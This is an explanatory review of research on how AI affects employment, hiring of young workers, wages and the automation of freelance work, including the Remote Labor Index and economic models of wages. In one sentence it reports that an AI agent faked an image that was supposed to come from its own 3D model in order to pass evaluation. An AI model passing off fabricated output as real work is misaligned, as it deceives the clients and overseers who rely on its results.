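Another solution is to give the AI and the person different jobs. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a trial with 15,965 hospital patients and 39 doctors. A program analyzed patients' electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, and warned the doctor when a patient was at high risk of dying. Researchers randomly chose which patients' doctors would get these warnings. Within 90 days, 3.6% of the patients in the AI group died, compared with 4.3% of the others. A difference in deaths is better evidence of a benefit than a score on written cases. The program detected risks that doctors might have missed, but it could not treat anyone, so AI alone was not an option.

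The best-known field study in offices is *Generative AI at Work* (2025) by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond. They followed 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies during customer chats, and agents decided whether to use them. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average.

The least experienced and least skilled agents gained most, improving in both speed and quality. The best agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did about as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no assistant. This is probably because the assistant had learned from successful agents' conversations and passed on what they knew. Like satellite navigation for drivers, it helps beginners but makes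 experience less scarce.

Newcomers don't always gain the most. In the kidney trial, doctors seemed to benefit about equally regardless of experience, though the trial was too small to rule out a difference. Go professionals at every level also improved.

People sometimes gain nothing from working with AI and don't notice. In 2025 the research organisation METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools as experienced programmers worked on large software projects they knew well. The programmers were 19% slower with AI but believed it had made them faster, as Rohde (2026) recounts in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and often had to clean up the code they did accept. The tools had no access to each project's unwritten history, such as which older versions the software still had to support.

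METR's result probably doesn't describe programmers today, because coding tools have improved greatly since early 2025. More recent data from Demirer and colleagues show large increases in coding activity, though the researchers did not assign the tools at random. METR's trial is still a good reason to distrust surveys in which workers estimate how much time AI saves them.

### Why don't productivity gains settle the question of jobs?

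If each customer-support agent resolves 15% more problems per hour, and customers have the same number of problems, the company needs 13% fewer hours of work. Customers won't contact support more often just because it costs the company less. The company could keep all its agents and offer longer opening hours or faster answers if it thought these were worth paying for.

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (2026), by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, shows how this choice might arise in better-paid work. More than 700 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble developed product ideas, alone or in pairs, with or without AI. On average, one person with AI did as well as two people without it. A manager could respond by pursuing twice as many ideas or by employing half as many people, and the experiment can't show which the manager would choose.

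Field trials also usually follow people a company has already hired. They can show that a worker with AI produces more than a worker without it, but the company makes hiring decisions for the whole workforce, and often later. Rohde argues that if companies hire fewer beginners because AI can produce similar work, they may eventually run short of people who understand the systems well enough to repair them.

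Even real synergy may not save a job, because employers care about cost as well as quality. Imagine an insurer deciding how to check claims, with these invented figures:

| Who checks the claim | Cost of checking | Error rate | Total cost if an error costs $100 | Total cost if an error costs $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | $10.00 | 10% | $20.00 | $110.00 |
| AI | $0.50 | 8% | $8.50 | $80.50 |
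| Person with AI | $6.00 | 5% | $11.00 | $56.00 |

The person and the AI together make the fewest errors in both cases. Yet the insurer saves money by using AI alone unless an error costs more than about $183. People are therefore less likely to be replaced in work where errors are expensive, provided that they reduce errors. If the person made the AI's answers worse, costlier errors would strengthen the case for using AI alone.

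A company may employ both people and AI even if they don't complement each other, as Banerjee and colleagues point out about their model of how organisations assign tasks. The employer in the model gives each task to whichever worker or AI costs least, including the risk of errors. It may use both because people are cheaper for some tasks and AI for others, or because a rule requires a minimum amount of human work, in which case the jobs depend on that rule.

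Competition makes the effect on total employment even harder to predict. A company that uses AI to offer better service may win customers and hire more people while its rivals cut jobs. Employment could then grow at the companies that use AI most while falling across the industry as a whole.

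## What do employment and wage data show so far?

Data up to late 2026 do not show AI causing general job losses. In the United States, though, employers have hired fewer young people in occupations exposed to AI, and the gap between those occupations and others has kept widening. Economists still dispute whether AI is the cause. The evidence on pay is weaker and less consistent.

If AI is already affecting work, exposed occupations should be diverging from the rest. The direction depends on what AI does to the people in them:

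| If AI mainly... | Pay in exposed jobs | Hiring | Total hours worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| replaces workers | falls or lags | falls first | fall later |
| makes workers more valuable | rises | rises | hold up or rise |
| opens skilled work to more people | falls or lags | rises | rise |
| has had little effect so far | moves as elsewhere | moves as elsewhere | move as elsewhere |

When employers need fewer people, hiring should fall before total hours do, because waiting for workers to leave is usually easier than dismissing them. Pay can also react slowly, since employers seldom cut the salaries of people they want to keep. Any of these patterns could have a cause other than AI, and most of the argument is about whether researchers have ruled out the other causes.

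### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month from January 2021 to June 2026, all at firms that stayed in the sample throughout. They sorted occupations into five groups by how susceptible their tasks were to AI, as rated by the language model GPT-4, and compared employment in these groups since November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

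Across all ages combined, they found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment grew by about 6% in the whole sample and by about 4% in the most exposed group.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. The shortfall had been 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

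Nearly half of the 19% gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so it does not mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs. Total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by only about 2%, while employment grew in every older age group, by as much as 11% among workers aged 35 to 40.

The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. Since 2022, workers of all ages have become less likely to leave their jobs, and the drop in departures among young workers was no smaller where exposure to AI was highest than where it was lowest. Economists call this a "low-hire, low-fire" labour market.

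A slow hiring market hurts young people even without AI, because most of them need to be hired. It could also hurt those heading for exposed occupations more than other young people, since many of these jobs require a degree and people enter them at 22 or later. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree and among 18-to-21-year-olds, where the difference in starting age matters less.

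### Does the gap depend on how people use AI?

The same study tried to separate substitution from complementarity, which most research on exposure does not do. It used records of conversations with Claude, which Anthropic had sorted by whether people handed a task over (automation) or worked on it with Claude's help (complementary use). The table shows how much employment changed between November 2022 and June 2026 in an occupation that scored one standard deviation higher on each measure. (A standard deviation is a typical distance from the average.)

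| Age | More automation | More complementary use |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8% | +1.6% |
| 26–30 | −3.6% | +1.0% |
| 41–49 | −0.8% | +2.4% |
| 50 and over | −0.6% | +1.5% |

The two declines for workers under 31 and the 2.4% gain for those aged 41–49 are too large to attribute to chance. The gain for those over 50 is borderline, and the other figures could easily be due to chance. The results for automation and for the older workers persisted with newer records from Claude.

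This is the study's best evidence that AI is involved, because a general slump in office work would not obviously be concentrated in occupations where people hand tasks over to AI. But the measure reflects how people use Claude, which may differ from how employers use other AI systems. Occupations where people hand over a lot of work may also share some other feature that has made them bad places to start a career.

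Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge learned from books, which is most of what new graduates offer, and complements knowledge gained through practice. Employment of older workers grew faster in jobs that depend more on practical experience. Employment of young workers grew more slowly in jobs that depend more on book learning, but this link was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for how many graduates worked in each occupation.

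### Could something other than AI explain the gap?

Any effect of ChatGPT on employment is hard to isolate because three other changes around the time of its release could each have reduced hiring in exposed occupations. Interest rates began rising in March 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. Technology companies were about to cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. A change in American tax law in 2022 also stopped companies from immediately deducting the full cost of research, including software development.

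To test some of the rival explanations, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the most and least exposed occupations while allowing for other differences between them. These are the gaps in employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25:

| What the comparison allows for | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 |
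| All three | −8.0 |

Accounting for interest rates barely changes the result. Higher rates mostly hurt industries such as construction, where exposure to AI is low, and the gap kept growing after rates had stabilised and begun to fall. The measure of sensitivity to interest rates uses data from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss some of the effect of the 2022 rate increases on office jobs.

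Over-hiring at technology companies is not the main explanation either. Leaving out computer occupations hardly changes the estimate, and leaving out technology firms reduces it only slightly. These results also count against the tax change as an explanation, since it can't easily explain why fewer young people work in customer support.

The pandemic is harder to dismiss as an explanation, because employment in exposed occupations rose and fell relative to other occupations before ChatGPT existed. For young workers, the most exposed occupations gained about 13 percentage points on the least exposed by mid-2020 and have since lost about 30, leaving them about 17 points below their pre-pandemic position. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a correction for over-hiring should have stopped in late 2022, when that gain had been erased. This is a good reply to the over-hiring explanation, but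 a weaker one to the possibility that whatever was already reducing hiring before ChatGPT simply continued.

Allowing for the share of graduates weakens the result most, cutting the gap in half. After allowing for all three factors, the remaining 8 points could be due to chance. Something unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt graduate jobs in general. Or AI may have hurt them, in which case allowing for education removes part of AI's effect from the estimate.

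The data can't easily separate the effect of AI from a problem specific to graduates, because graduates make up no more than 35% of workers in any occupation in the least exposed group. Among occupations with few graduates, the most exposed lost young workers while the least exposed gained them, which a problem specific to graduates would not explain. But in occupations where most workers have degrees, employment of young people fell overall, and exposure to AI made less difference.

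### How well does the payroll sample represent the country?

ADP's clients in the study are larger than typical American firms, and more of their workers are in exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their results with the American Community Survey, a government survey of households. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap for young workers between the most and least exposed occupations was 13.2 points in the payroll sample but only 2.2 points in the survey, small enough to be due to chance.

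The two sources give similar results in professional, information and financial services, where the gap was 23.1 points in the payroll sample and 21.3 in the survey. They differ mostly in education, health and public administration, where young people's employment in the survey grew much faster in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed. Part of the difference may come from a change in how the Census Bureau estimates immigration, which affected how it weighted the survey's 2024 answers.

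Employers in office industries do seem to have hired fewer young people in exposed jobs, but the 19% figure probably overstates the gap in the country as a whole. The study warns against applying its figures to the whole economy and doesn't claim to have measured what AI caused, so the gap can't be read as a count of jobs that AI has taken.

### Danish workers before and after chatbots

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys about AI to official Danish records of each worker's earnings and hours. The surveys, from late 2023 and 2024, covered 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations at 7,000 workplaces. The study compared how earnings and hours changed for workers and workplaces that had adopted chatbots and for those that had not.

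*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* found differences close to zero, with estimates precise enough to rule out effects larger than 2% after two years. The result was the same for heavy users, early adopters, workers who reported large benefits and workplaces that had invested substantially in AI. It also held in occupations with flexible pay, so rigid salaries probably don't explain the result.

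In the latest version of the Danish study, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), most employers in exposed occupations had introduced chatbot initiatives, and workers reported that the tools made them more productive. Some workers had new tasks, such as overseeing AI or fitting it into existing systems. Chatbot users were also more likely to move to better-paid occupations, but according to the paper, too few had done so to affect average earnings.

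The Danish study also found no effect in early-career jobs, which is hard to reconcile with the American payroll data. The earlier date of the Danish surveys can't fully explain the difference, because the gap in the payroll sample had already reached about 13 points by 2024.

The results may differ partly because the studies compare different groups. A survey of people working in exposed occupations would not include graduates who were never hired. Lower hiring could still reduce a workplace's total hours, but comparing workplaces with and without chatbots would reveal this only if those with chatbots cut back more. If all employers hired less because they expected AI to improve, the comparison would show no effect. The countries may also differ enough that a result from one is little guide to the other.

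### The American labour market as a whole

The Budget Lab at Yale, an economic policy research centre, looks for effects of AI across the whole American labour market. In an analysis dated 14 October 2026, it found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*.

Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* explains the method behind the Lab's first report, in 2025. The researchers measured how the mix of occupations had changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the share of workers in the most vulnerable occupations should have shrunk. They found that the labour market was broadly stable.

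This is good evidence against large, general job losses, but it could easily miss what Brynjolfsson and colleagues found. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the payroll sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups of occupations in 2022. An 11% fall in employment among these young, exposed workers over three and a half years comes to less than 0.7% of all jobs in the sample, which ordinary job growth elsewhere would hide.

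Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the government's monthly household survey to examine June, July and August 2026, when many new graduates were looking for work and AI was in wide use. Recent graduates' unemployment did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or of young people without degrees.

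Some discouraged graduates stop looking for work, so official figures no longer count them as unemployed. When Fairlie and Wu included those who said they wanted a job, the unemployment rate was nearly two percentage points higher, but it still showed no significant increase in 2026.

Both findings could be right. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but took a warehouse job doesn't count as unemployed, and the payroll data did show young people's employment growing in less exposed occupations. If that is what happened, the damage would appear in graduates' occupations and pay rather than in their unemployment rate. The household survey is also fairly small once researchers divide it by age and occupation, so it could miss a modest rise in unemployment.

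Layoffs have stayed low too. *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)* (Berger, 2026) reports that fewer than 200,000 Americans a week filed new claims for unemployment benefits in September 2026. In the same month, job postings on Indeed rose above their level of a year earlier, after almost four years of decline. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs considers AI layoffs merely delayed.

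But employers can also reduce their workforce by hiring less, and *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) suggests that AI may be slowing hiring. Slower hiring across the economy has many possible causes, though, so comparing jobs exposed to AI with other jobs is more informative than looking at the economy-wide total.

### How widely do people use AI at work?

Adoption limits how many workers AI can have replaced, so researchers working with the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis have measured it with a nationally representative survey, described in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Monroe, 2026). In more than 80% of occupations, over a fifth of workers used generative AI, but the same was true of only about 40% of tasks, according to a summary in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026).

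AI has reached most occupations, but many workers and tasks within them remain untouched. Potts (2026), in *A New Study Suggests That Robots Aren’t Taking Your Job Anytime Soon*, takes the St. Louis research as a sign that adoption falls short of the industry's claims. Limited adoption helps explain why total employment has not fallen, but it is weaker evidence about the future because adoption can rise quickly.

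The survey also shows that exposure measures account for only about half of the variation in how much workers use AI. Much of the other research compares exposed with unexposed occupations, so it is partly comparing AI users with other AI users, which would tend to understate any effect of using AI.

Records of chatbot conversations have a different weakness, in that they tend to show general categories of use, such as editing or programming, whereas workers describe the purpose of their work. A lawyer who asks Claude to tighten a paragraph may be preparing a case, but the record could look like editing.

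### Is AI holding back pay?

Edlich and Slok, who work for the investment firm Apollo Global Management, think AI is affecting pay before it affects jobs. They compared American occupations from 2015 to 2025 and used records of Claude usage to identify those highly exposed to AI. After 2023, real wages (wages after inflation) in highly exposed occupations grew by 6.7% less than in the others. They found no effect on employment and concluded that firms were keeping the gains from AI by holding down pay.

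The estimated loss is $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. That is 6.7% of a salary of roughly $72,000, so the 6.7% seems to be the total gap that opened after 2023, not a further gap added each year.

The lowest-paid workers seem to have lost the most. The Next Web's *Apollo finds AI is hitting paychecks rather than payrolls* reports a gap of 10.7% in the lowest-paid quarter, 5.4% in the second and 4.0% in the third, with no significant effect in the highest-paid quarter. Edlich and Slok put the gap at 24.3% among service workers.

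Only 11 of the 321 occupations behind these figures counted as highly exposed (Axios, *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay*, 2026). That is an average of fewer than three in each of the four pay groups, so a problem in one occupation, such as a struggling industry, could produce much of its group's result.

Ifeng's *AI暂时还没抢走你的工作，但已经在冲击你的钱包* (2026) relays further objections by other economists from a CNBC report. Ben Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute said the sample was too small to be convincing. He added that if AI makes software cheaper, companies may spend the savings on other workers and raise their pay, so exposed occupations would fall behind partly because others had gained. Daron Acemoglu saw no convincing evidence yet that AI had noticeably changed pay in any industry or group.

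The payroll data don't show a large effect on pay either. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base salaries between more and less exposed occupations. Among people who stayed in the same job, pay grew somewhat more slowly in exposed occupations, but the difference was small compared with the gap in young people's employment. Base salaries exclude bonuses, overtime, commissions and shares, so employers could have cut these without it showing in the data.

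Average pay can also mislead when hiring changes. If an occupation has one junior worker on $50,000 for every two senior workers on $80,000, the average is $70,000. If employers then cut the number of juniors by a fifth, the average rises to about $71,400, although nobody has had a pay rise. A fall in entry-level hiring could therefore hide a small fall in pay.

American pay in general has been weak. Ifeng reports that real wages and salaries fell by 0.4% in the year to June 2026. Labour's share of income in the business sector outside farming fell to 52.8% in the second quarter, the lowest since records began in 1947, continuing a decline that began decades before ChatGPT. AI may have contributed, but pay had risen unusually fast during the pandemic and was bound to slow eventually. New jobs have also been mostly in lower-paid work such as hospitality, which lowers the average.

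### Customer support and freelancers

If AI replaces workers, customer support should be among the first jobs affected, because much of the work is answering similar questions in writing or speech. In the payroll data, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of early-career workers had fallen substantially in both customer support and software development. An AI assistant could cause such a fall without taking over the whole job. If it helps each agent resolve more problems, as it did in the customer-support study described earlier, a company can manage with fewer newcomers.

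The payroll records do not identify employers, so the researchers could not check whether companies that adopted AI hired less. They compared states instead and found that young people's employment across the most exposed occupations fell most in states with the most Claude use per person in the labour force. This is consistent with AI replacing workers, but those states may differ from the others in ways unrelated to AI.

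Demand for freelancers should respond to AI even faster than regular employment does, because a client who no longer needs a writer can stop posting jobs without ending an employment contract or giving notice. Studies of freelance websites have found large falls in postings for tasks that generative AI can do. With so little delay, these falls are some of the clearest evidence that AI is substituting for human workers.

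Findings from freelance job postings may not carry over to ordinary employment. A freelance posting is often for a single task, such as writing a product description, so AI can replace the whole job by doing that task. An employee usually has other tasks that the employer still needs someone to do. Postings are also an imperfect measure of paid work, because clients may post fewer but larger projects or move to another website.

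### Why do the studies disagree?

One reason is that exposure doesn't separate workers whom AI replaces from workers whom it helps. David Autor and Neil Thompson, in research also reported by Ifeng, compared two clerical jobs that computers changed over 40 years. Employment of accounting clerks fell by 32% while their pay rose by 39%. Employment of inventory clerks grew by 175% while their pay fell by 13%. A study that put both jobs in one "exposed" group could find little effect on average, despite these large changes.

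Another reason is that hiring can fall sharply before employment does. Suppose 15% of an occupation's workers leave each year and employers normally replace them all. If employers then hire 20% fewer people, employment falls by only 3% in the first year. Hiring data would show the 20% drop, but a researcher with only employment data might not notice anything unusual. The drop in hiring would be easiest to see among the youngest workers, because nearly all of them are recent hires.

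No single row of the table of predictions fits all the evidence. For young Americans in office jobs, the evidence best fits substitution, with less hiring and few layoffs. Their pay has not clearly fallen, but that may be because starting salaries are slow to adjust. Employment of experienced workers has grown slightly faster where people use AI as an aid, which fits complementarity, but complementarity also predicts higher pay, and their pay has not clearly risen. In Denmark, where the records also cover hours, the evidence best fits AI having had little effect on earnings or hours.

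These results also come from different stages of the technology. The Danish surveys covered chatbots in 2023 and 2024, before companies could hand long tasks to AI agents. Edlich and Slok's wage data end in 2025. The payroll data run to June 2026 and show the gap between young workers in exposed occupations and their peers still growing.

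## Why do some argue that displacement will win in the end?

The employment data describe AI that still can't do many of the tasks in an ordinary job. Some economists and AI researchers accept that AI makes many workers more valuable today, but expect it to displace most of them eventually. Their argument has three premises:

1. People complement machines only while production needs some task that machines can't do, or can do only at a higher cost.
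2. AI is taking over more of these tasks, and this will continue until none are left.
3. When new tasks appear, AI will be able to do those as well.

If all three are true, complementarity lasts only until AI can cheaply do the last task that needed a person. Rising pay in the meantime would not count against the argument, because a bottleneck can make workers very valuable until a machine removes it. Data on current jobs therefore can't settle the question, and examining the premises is more useful.

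### The horse analogy

Wassily Leontief, who won the Nobel Prize in economics in 1973, wrote in 1983 that human labour would lose its leading role in production, just as horses had lost theirs on farms when tractors arrived.

For decades before that, machines had made horses more useful. Railways moved goods between cities, so horses had more loads to haul to and from the stations. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in 2015 that the number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million. Then engines became good enough to do the hauling, and by 1960 only about 3 million of the animals were left.

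Someone in 1900 looking back over 60 years of data would have concluded that machines complement horses. The analogy is a good warning against assuming that human jobs will last because they have survived so far, but it does not show that machines will replace people as they replaced horses.

When machines took over farm work, horses had little to offer except muscle, whereas people could leave and learn to keep accounts or teach. This is a good explanation of why earlier machines did not make people redundant. As Zeytoon-Nejad points out, those machines mostly replaced physical effort and complemented human thought. AI increasingly replaces thought too, and it is not obvious what third ability most people could sell.

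Another reply is that people, unlike horses, are customers, so there will always be demand for what the economy produces. But meeting that demand doesn't necessarily require workers, since someone who lives on dividends can buy things that machines make.

Brynjolfsson and McAfee added that people can own capital and vote, so they could share in the income from machines or pass laws to protect themselves. This is a good reason to think people need not become poor, but it doesn't show that employers would still want their labour.

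### How quickly is AI taking over remote work?

The most direct evidence that AI is taking over more tasks comes from the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a test made up of 240 freelance projects that professionals had already completed, including floor plans, animated advertisements and sound effects for video games. The median project had taken the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

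An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and has to produce the finished work. Three people then compare the result with the professional's version and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The share of projects that pass is called the automation rate. It has risen quickly:

| Date | Best AI agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
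| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The November figure, from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, is about twice the 21.3% scored by the next best model in its table. The rise is due partly to better models and partly to how the agents were run. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the agents tested in July had up to 24 hours for each project, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. Freelancers have little reason to care which of these caused the rise, since clients can use the same methods.

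The index leaves out a lot of remote work. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that involve talking to the client, such as tutoring, or working in a team, such as project management. They also excluded work that takes time to evaluate, such as improving a website's position in search results. Every project came with instructions clear enough for a stranger to follow, whereas a large part of many office jobs is finding out what the client or manager wants. Some exclusions may have made AI look worse, though. AI is good at programming, for example, but the index omits the programming behind websites because it is hard to judge in a browser.

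An automation rate of 41.3% also does not mean that clients could save 41.3% of what they spend, because they would have to pay for running the AI and checking its work. Suppose a client tries AI first and pays a freelancer $200 if the result isn't good enough. At a success rate of 2.5%, this saves money only if those costs total less than $5. At 41.3%, the limit is about $83.

In July, the Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 on each project, so trying AI first might still not save money on the median project. It makes more financial sense for expensive projects. At the mean price of $633, trying AI first would break even if the attempt cost about $261, and the Center found that AI's success rate did not fall as projects took professionals longer.

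Someone also has to work out which results are good. When the Center tried an AI judge, the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while human judges passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that was supposed to come from its 3D model. An AI judge could catch this only by opening and inspecting the 3D file.

Tests at Epoch AI, a research organisation, also suggest that AI is some way from replacing whole employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested AI models on tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best models scored 65% on average, so their work may be useful as a draft, but somebody still has to finish it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) then tested six models, including the two in its title, and found that none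 met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

AI is clearly taking over more of the work that begins with a written brief and ends with a file. It is much less certain that this will continue until no tasks are left, because the remaining tasks may be the hardest, and some may depend on abilities that the index does not measure.

### Will people get the new work?

The economist Daniel Susskind argues in *A World Without Work* (2020) that if AI takes over present tasks and new ones emerge, we should not assume the new ones will go to people, because machines may be better placed to do them. Economists often accuse those who fear automation of the "lump of labour fallacy", the mistaken belief that there is a fixed amount of work to share out. Susskind's argument does not depend on that belief, because he agrees that the amount of work can grow.

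He calls the contrary belief, that people will be better than machines at whatever tasks come into demand, the "superiority assumption". It was reasonable when each machine could do only a few things. Mazeika and colleagues give the example of the electronic calculator, which replaced people who did arithmetic for a living but couldn't do the other jobs they went on to learn. An AI that could do all of today's remote work would probably have general skills that it could also use in new kinds of remote work.

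In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) argue that new jobs recombine very small tasks that people were already doing. Their example is prompt engineering, the job of writing instructions for AI. A prompt engineer decides what result is wanted, writes an instruction, reads the answer, evaluates it and decides whether to try again. People did all of these things before chatbots existed, so an AI that could do each of them might be able to do the new job as soon as it existed.

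But an AI that can do every part of a job may still be unable to do the whole job, because errors multiply, as in the O-ring model. If it gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time, it gets all ten right only about 60% of the time. Somebody also has to notice that the new job is worth doing and work out what counts as doing it well. Current models have difficulty with whole projects, which suggests that people would still get much of the new work today.

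OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* (November 2026), based on research with the freelance website Upwork, finds that freelance projects related to AI have larger budgets and involve more hours than other projects. This shows that AI creates paid work for people, but not that it creates as much as it removes.

Susskind's argument requires only that AI learn new tasks before people have had time to build careers on them. If retraining takes two years and AI catches up after ten, a displaced worker can earn a living from the new skill for eight years. If AI catches up after one year, the retraining is wasted. Developers can also copy a model once it has learned a task, whereas each person has to learn the task separately. Susskind expects demand for human work to wither gradually and unevenly.

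### What happens to wages before AI can do everything?

Korinek and Suh model the approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform all tasks that humans can. They rank tasks by how much computation a machine would need to do them. Machines can do every task below a certain level, which rises over time. The tasks are gross complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, so the tasks that only people can do initially limit output, which makes human labor valuable.

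In this model, wages can collapse while people are still necessary. As machines take over tasks, workers crowd into the remaining ones. Eventually there aren't enough of those tasks for everyone, and some workers have to compete with machines for the others. No employer will then pay a worker more than it costs to use a machine.

Korinek and Suh start with 61% of tasks automated and 4.6 units of machinery for each unit of labour, which gives workers about 66% of income. If the amount of machinery stayed the same, their equations would give these results (in the model's units):

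| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61% (start) | 2.14 | 1.40 | 66% |
| 70% | 2.54 | 1.17 | 46% |
| 75% | 2.71 | 0.92 | 34% |
| 82% | 2.80 | 0.50 | 18% |

The wage falls by 64% even though only people can do the last 18% of tasks. But automation also makes it profitable to build more machinery, and more machinery makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. If the amount of machinery had doubled by the time machines could do 75% of tasks, the wage would be 2.04, well above its starting level. Wages therefore depend on how fast investment grows relative to automation. Once machines can do every task, the wage is 0.50 however much machinery there is.

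Korinek and Suh simulate four versions of this race:

| Scenario | Progress of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over about 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Keep rising, roughly in line with output |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
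| Bout of automation | Machines take over many tasks quickly, then progress slows | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

The "bout of automation" scenario shows that a collapse in wages need not be permanent. If a long tail of difficult tasks remains, investment can catch up with automation and make workers scarce again, though this takes nine years. In a version where workers have different skills, a shrinking group of "superstars" earns more and more while most people's labour loses value.

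Whether displacement wins in the end therefore depends on whether machines will ever be able to do the hardest tasks. Korinek and Suh think they will, because the human brain has finite computing power, which limits how complex human tasks can be. This is a plausible argument that machines could in principle do everything, but it is little help in predicting when they could or whether it would be cheap. The simulations are also illustrations rather than forecasts. In both AGI scenarios, for example, the economy ends up growing by 18% a year.

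### Restrepo's limit on wages

In *We Won't be Missed*, the economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) considers what happens after AGI arrives and computing power becomes abundant. He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work is essential for the economy to keep growing, and includes producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure and advancing science. Supplementary work is work that people may value but that growth doesn't depend on. He suggests it may include hospitality, literature, design, customer support and the work of judges.

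Restrepo shows that AI eventually does all kinds of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too. If only people could do a bottleneck task, its price would rise without limit as the rest of the economy grew. At some point the task would be worth automating, however much computing power that took. Some supplementary work may remain entirely human, because the computing power would be more useful elsewhere.

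The value of an hour of work then depends on how much computing power it saves:

highest possible wage = computing power needed to do an hour of the person's work × price of computing power

Suppose $3 of computing power can do an hour of a bookkeeper's work. No employer will pay a bookkeeper more than $3 for that hour, because the employer could buy the computing power instead. If bookkeepers were willing to work for $2, employers would choose them over AI until competition pushed the wage up to $3.

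Wages stay below this limit in supplementary work that AI never takes over. Fortune (2026) presented Restrepo's paper as arguing that most human work won't be automated. Restrepo more cautiously calls it an "intriguing possibility" that much of today's work may never be automated. But these jobs would survive only if people did them for less than the cost of the computing power needed to do them.

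Labour's share of income would approach zero as computers did more of the work, even if wages did not fall. Workers would get half of all income if computers did as much work as people, measured by the computing power needed, and 1% if computers did 99 times as much. Almost all the growth would go to the owners of computing power.

How suddenly wages fall depends on what limits automation. If computing power is scarce, AI takes over tasks gradually and workers have time to move to other work. If computing power is plentiful but algorithms are the limit, an occupation's pay can drop as soon as someone finds a way for AI to do the last task in it that still required a person.

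### Does comparative advantage protect workers?

A common reply to fears of displacement is that people will keep their jobs even if AI is better at everything, because computing power is limited. This argument applies the principle of comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo used to explain trade. A lawyer who types faster than any secretary may still hire one, because typing would take time away from legal work. In the same way, it might make sense to leave bookkeeping to people if the computing power could be used to design drugs instead.

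Restrepo agrees that scarce computing power would keep human labour useful. The bookkeeper who works for an hour frees $3 worth of computing power for something else, which is worth paying for. Comparative advantage therefore gives people a good chance of finding work, but it doesn't guarantee a wage they can live on.

Even if there is always some wage at which people could keep their jobs, it may be too low to live on. The economic historian Gregory Clark pointed out in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) that there was always a wage at which every horse could have stayed employed, but that it would not have paid for the horse's feed. Similarly, a person in a rich country can't live on $3 an hour at today's prices.

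Restrepo also rejects the idea that AI and people would each specialise in different work. When a very large country trades with a very small one, the large country may produce both goods and set their relative price. AI would be like the large country, doing bookkeeping as well as drug design, so human bookkeepers would have to match its price.

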